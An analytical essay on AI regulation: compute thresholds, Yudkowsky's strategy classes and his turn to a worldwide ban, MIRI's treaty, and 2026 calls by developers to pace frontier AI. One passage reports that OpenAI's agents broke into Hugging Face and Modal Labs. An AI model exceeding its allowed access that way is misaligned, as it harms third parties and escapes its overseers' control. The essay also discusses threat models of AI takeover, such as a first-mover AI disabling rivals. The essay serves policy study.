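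California's threshold already shows the problem. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's record of its models' pretraining loss and disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

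Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than most corporate advice on regulation. But the lower threshold would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years.

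The EU already uses 10^25 as a threshold, but only as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous enough to need the extra duties, and the European Commission can impose them on a model below it. California requires its technology department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Both approaches are better than a fixed number, as long as officials hear about a powerful model that falls below the threshold. McCandlish wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

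Treaties have less room to adjust. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, and called it "really bad news" for most agreements that would rely on verifying computing. *AI 2040: Plan A* argued that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than outsiders believed, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, and that its largest ones may well have used more.

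Lowering the limit also gives inspectors more projects to find, including smaller ones. A developer who trains for 90 days on B200 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed needs about 14,000 chips for a run of 10^26 operations, enough to fill a large building. A run of 10^25 needs about 1,400 chips, and a run of 10^24 needs about 140, which fit in two of Nvidia's large racks. Hibbard was confident that an illegal project's enormous resources would give it away, but that no longer holds for a project this small.

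## Yudkowsky's later argument about who must cooperate, and his turn towards a ban

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky classified policies by whether a single hidden project would defeat them or barely affect them. Hibbard had disputed a draft of the chapter in June 2006, and the final version appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's (2008) collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter, Yudkowsky recommended building a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. Fifteen years after its publication, he was calling for a worldwide halt, the kind of policy he had called impossible in the chapter.

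### Everyone, most people or one group

| Class of strategy | Who has to act | Yudkowsky's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, because one defector or a small group can cause a catastrophe | Halting or relinquishing a technology; building only AIs that never exceed a fixed level of ability |
| Majoritarian | Most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations | Slowing down a dangerous technology; laws that make researchers report their Friendliness strategies or penalise them for damage |
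| Local | One group with enough will, talent and money for a particular task | Speeding up a desirable technology; making the first powerful AI Friendly |

Yudkowsky dismissed unanimous strategies as "unworkable". Such a strategy would be needed if a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs, and no AI could stop people from building more. He compared that situation to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new AI had a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, the total risk from a hundred would be about 63 per cent.

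Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies such as legislation sometimes worked for people with decades to spare. Supporters have to start a movement, turn it into a recognised political force and then defeat its opponents. They also need luck, a public already willing to listen, and helpful events they can't arrange. He warned that history books make this look easier than it is, because they mostly leave out the movements that failed. He wrote that anyone unwilling to give their whole life to the cause should not bother, and that one life would not be enough.

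Yudkowsky thought that raising 100 million dollars for a local strategy would be hard, but vastly easier than changing global politics. The comparison is uneven, because the money would only pay for an attempt to build a Friendly AI, whereas the political change would already be a success. He acknowledged that the technical problem was extremely difficult, so the project might fail even with the money. His argument about time also looks weak in hindsight, because a movement that began in 2006 would have had two decades by now.

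Yudkowsky's deeper objection to laws was that they stop most offenders but not all. That is good enough only if the first powerful AI can't cause a global catastrophe by itself, and if a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. He wrote that people could no more choose whether one defector can cause such a catastrophe than they could choose the speed of light. This seems too strong, because the damage a rogue AI can do depends partly on how much computing power it can seize and how well other people have secured their machines, and law can affect both.

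Yudkowsky expected a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mostly on the first mind to pass some threshold. An unfriendly first mover could wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one could prevent hostile AIs from being created. One possible threshold is when self-improvement sustains itself, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If the figure is 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely, and the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,160 rounds. This tiny difference separates a modest gain from an explosion, and nobody knew which a real AI would produce. Hanson's example of the engineer concerned the same question.

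In another of his scenarios, one AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, reaches nanotechnology six hours ahead, and can then disable the rival's research. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020. A university team came close to matching it within a year, and neither gained a decisive advantage. The chapter imagined a fast AI getting from protein folding to nanotechnology in about a week, but nobody has yet managed that step. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, however, because AlphaFold was a narrow program with no plans of its own.

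Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) found some of the chapter's claims about the speed of a takeover implausible, but pointed out that the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage. That is right for the choice of strategy, but speed matters for regulation. A government has time to act if the leader needs two years to overtake everyone, and much less if it needs a week.

Yudkowsky had also become less hostile to one kind of rule. In the 2006 draft, which MIRI's website carries in Korean as *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, he wrote that he would not campaign for restrictions on the use of supercomputers in AI research, because their benefit was uncertain and the whole field would fight them. But he would not spend much effort opposing them either, because he did not expect Friendly AI researchers to need such machines. He could imagine rules that controlled a small number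 of very expensive computers, but he worried that laptops would eventually become as powerful as those supercomputers, and that the raw material of AI, unlike enriched uranium, was already in people's phones and dishwashers.

### Hibbard's question

The local strategy has a political difficulty, which Hibbard had raised in his question for the Singularity Summit. He asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over before governments could react and, if not, who would enforce its design. If SIAI did not plan to be first, its design was only advice, and a careless project could ignore it. If it did, a few people at a private institute were proposing to settle the future of everyone on Earth without asking them.

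Yudkowsky comes close to accepting the second answer in his chapter. He writes that the first powerful AI must be Friendly, and that such an AI could prevent hostile ones from arising. Any AI able to do that would also be more powerful than any government. He might have replied that a Friendly AI would not "take over" in any way people would regret, but they would have had to take that on trust.

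Two years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had tried to answer the question of whose wishes the AI would serve. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. He hoped this would leave people no motive to fight over the AI's initial programming. Hibbard objected in December 2005 that the theory ignored politics before the Singularity. The objection is sound, because the theory describes what the AI should do after the programmers succeed but explains little about why anyone should let them try. A government that doubted the institute's promise would have good reason to stop the project or seize it.

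James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Hibbard that the debate had paid too little attention to regulation. For the summit, he suggested Gary Marchant, a law professor who had written on whether global rules for genetics and nanotechnology could work. In a later workshop paper, Hibbard raised his question again and called the institute's position "puzzling".

The local strategy also encourages imitation, because any group that trusts itself more than its rivals can conclude that it should build AI first. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but DeepMind and OpenAI both began as small groups that worried about the danger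 and thought they should handle it themselves.

Luke Muehlhauser and Hibbard returned to the problem in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, while Muehlhauser was running the institute. Hibbard told him that speeding up safety research and slowing down other AI research worldwide would take "intense political effort". Even after somebody learned how to build a safe AI, he said, making everyone use that knowledge would be a political problem. The institute eventually agreed with him that politics was needed. Hibbard was unsure about slowing AI down, because he thought AI could help against poverty, disease and ageing if people got the politics right.

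### From building it first to not building it

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. A week later, in the *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as methods improved, which addresses the problem of fixed limits, such as Hibbard's, becoming outdated. Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary.

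Yudkowsky's view of alignment had changed the most. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to increase a typical project's programming work by at most a tenth. In late 2020, MIRI told its supporters that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In *Time*, he wrote that "there is no plan" and that progress in AI capabilities was "vastly, vastly ahead" of progress in alignment.

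He had also stopped trusting the leading projects. In 2001 he had counted on the brightest researchers to lead the field and handle the problem, but by 2008 he was already describing how that could go wrong. In the chapter he warned that neural networks are opaque and that their inventors were not thinking about Friendliness. His "nightmare scenario" was a stock of powerful, publicly available techniques that can produce an unfriendly AI, but can't produce a Friendly one unless researchers redo three decades of work. The description fits today's large models quite well, since they are neural networks and their makers have trouble explaining what happens inside them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that developers grow such systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose the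 systems' goals.

The failure of alignment also explains why he did not fall back on ordinary legislation. In the chapter he accepted that, if intelligence did not jump sharply, people could switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. AI has so far improved over years, with several companies at similar levels, which is roughly the case he had in mind. But the fallback works only if somebody knows how to build a stable Friendly AI that others can copy, and he no longer thought anyone did.

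Yudkowsky's opinion of politics changed much less. He turned to a ban because he had lost hope in the alternative, not because he had come to trust legislators. According to Hibbard, he had predicted in 2001 that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". In 2023 he still thought it would feel like a miracle if his own proposal were adopted. He believed it would pass only if policymakers realised that with business as usual "their own kids are going to die too".

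His arithmetic from 2001 shows why that was enough to reverse his conclusion. He had assumed a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if nobody attempted a ban. If the risk were 99 per cent, a ban with a 5 per cent chance of success would be worth trying even if its failure made extinction certain, because the total risk would fall to 95 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is illustrative, but the book's title implies that the risk is not much lower. Someone who still puts the risk at 20 per cent can accept everything else Yudkowsky says about politics and reject the ban.

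He still believed that one defector could kill everyone, and that developers would have to succeed on the "first really critical try". Part of his new advice had already appeared in the 2008 chapter, where he wrote that the only defence against a hostile AI with overwhelming abilities is "not to build it in the first place", and called this excellent advice.

### MIRI's treaty

A halt seemed impossible in 2008 because it needed everyone to agree. MIRI now tries to avoid that requirement by focusing on the supply of computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of companies design and manufacture. A halt would therefore need only the agreement of the states that control the chips, provided they can compel other states to comply.

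Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, worked this out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. People could keep using current AI that was safe. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone using a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could not train a prohibited model quickly.

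Better algorithms would shorten those five years, so the agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This restriction revives Joy's most controversial idea, a limit on the pursuit of knowledge. It is also the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because inspectors cannot monitor theoretical work as easily as they can count chips.

Much of the rest resembles Hibbard's 2003 draft, which combined a computing limit with chip controls and inspectors. When Hibbard posted it, Yudkowsky attacked the goal it prescribed for AI. MIRI has kept the same kind of limit but prescribes no goal, because it does not believe anyone knows how to give a superintelligence one.

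The agreement is not meant to rule out superhuman AI forever. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) predicts catastrophe if anyone builds it "using present methods", which leaves open the possibility of better methods later. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, sets no end date for its central prohibition. In the LessWrong discussion of *New Report*, one participant considered the objection that MIRI's treaty lacks an exit plan, and answered that the treaty sets up an international body that can change the rules. This gives the members a way to end the halt, but no test of when ending it would be safe.

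Persuading the two leading states to join is a bigger obstacle. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. But such alliances form when both sides can see the threat, and Trump has told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

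Negotiation could be slow even if it did. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions that the START treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Talks of the same length starting now would end in late 2035. Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about how much time political strategies need also applies to his own treaty.

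### The developers ask for limits

Many people who build AI now also want governments to be able to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) noted that they included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

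The statement asks for much less than MIRI does. Mowshowitz (TheZvi) stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement seeks to prepare ways of coordinating and does not ask anyone to slow down now. But it is hard to dismiss its signatories as outsiders who misunderstand the technology. Altman had been a leading advocate of fast development until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. In 2003 Yudkowsky had trusted people clever enough to build a safe AI to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the people who lead the field in 2026 are asking a government to help them cooperate.

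Amodei has gone further than the statement. In June he wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that regulators should test frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published a plan for slowing development on 12 September, and that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

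On 30 November he followed it with principles for legislation. Laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to independent audits and let evaluators work inside them. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, discuss the plan alongside a memo that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, published the same day. The memo proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

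Amodei's plan is a majoritarian strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, since a majority in one country's legislature could enact most of it. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether such a strategy can be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that careful developers and good laws can make the risk very small. He therefore opposes a general pause. Yudkowsky uses a similar image, a deck of cards, but he thinks that with present methods nearly every card is fatal. Amodei's waiting period makes sense if 60 to 90 days of testing can find a model's faults and developers know how to fix them, but otherwise it delays the disaster by a few months per model.

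David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes an agency that has come to serve the companies it oversees. Applied to Amodei, it implies that Anthropic wants rules that would protect its position. There are grounds for this suspicion, because audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, and a waiting period that applies to everyone could preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

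Other facts fit the charge less well. The plan targets frontier laboratories, so its requirements would never apply to most small companies. The wait would also hurt Anthropic, whose models already do much of its research. And a company can benefit from a rule that makes everyone safer, as a careful airline benefits from inspections that ground a careless competitor.

The charge is more useful as a warning about who writes the details of regulation. Hibbard had predicted that AI companies would pay lawyers to complicate regulation in their favour. Karpf's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and he wants regulation, but he does not want the industry to police itself. Amodei's plan partly meets that demand, because the government could block a model. How far it does so depends on whether the evaluators answer to the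 public or to the laboratories they work in.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law, but that the White House may resist. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
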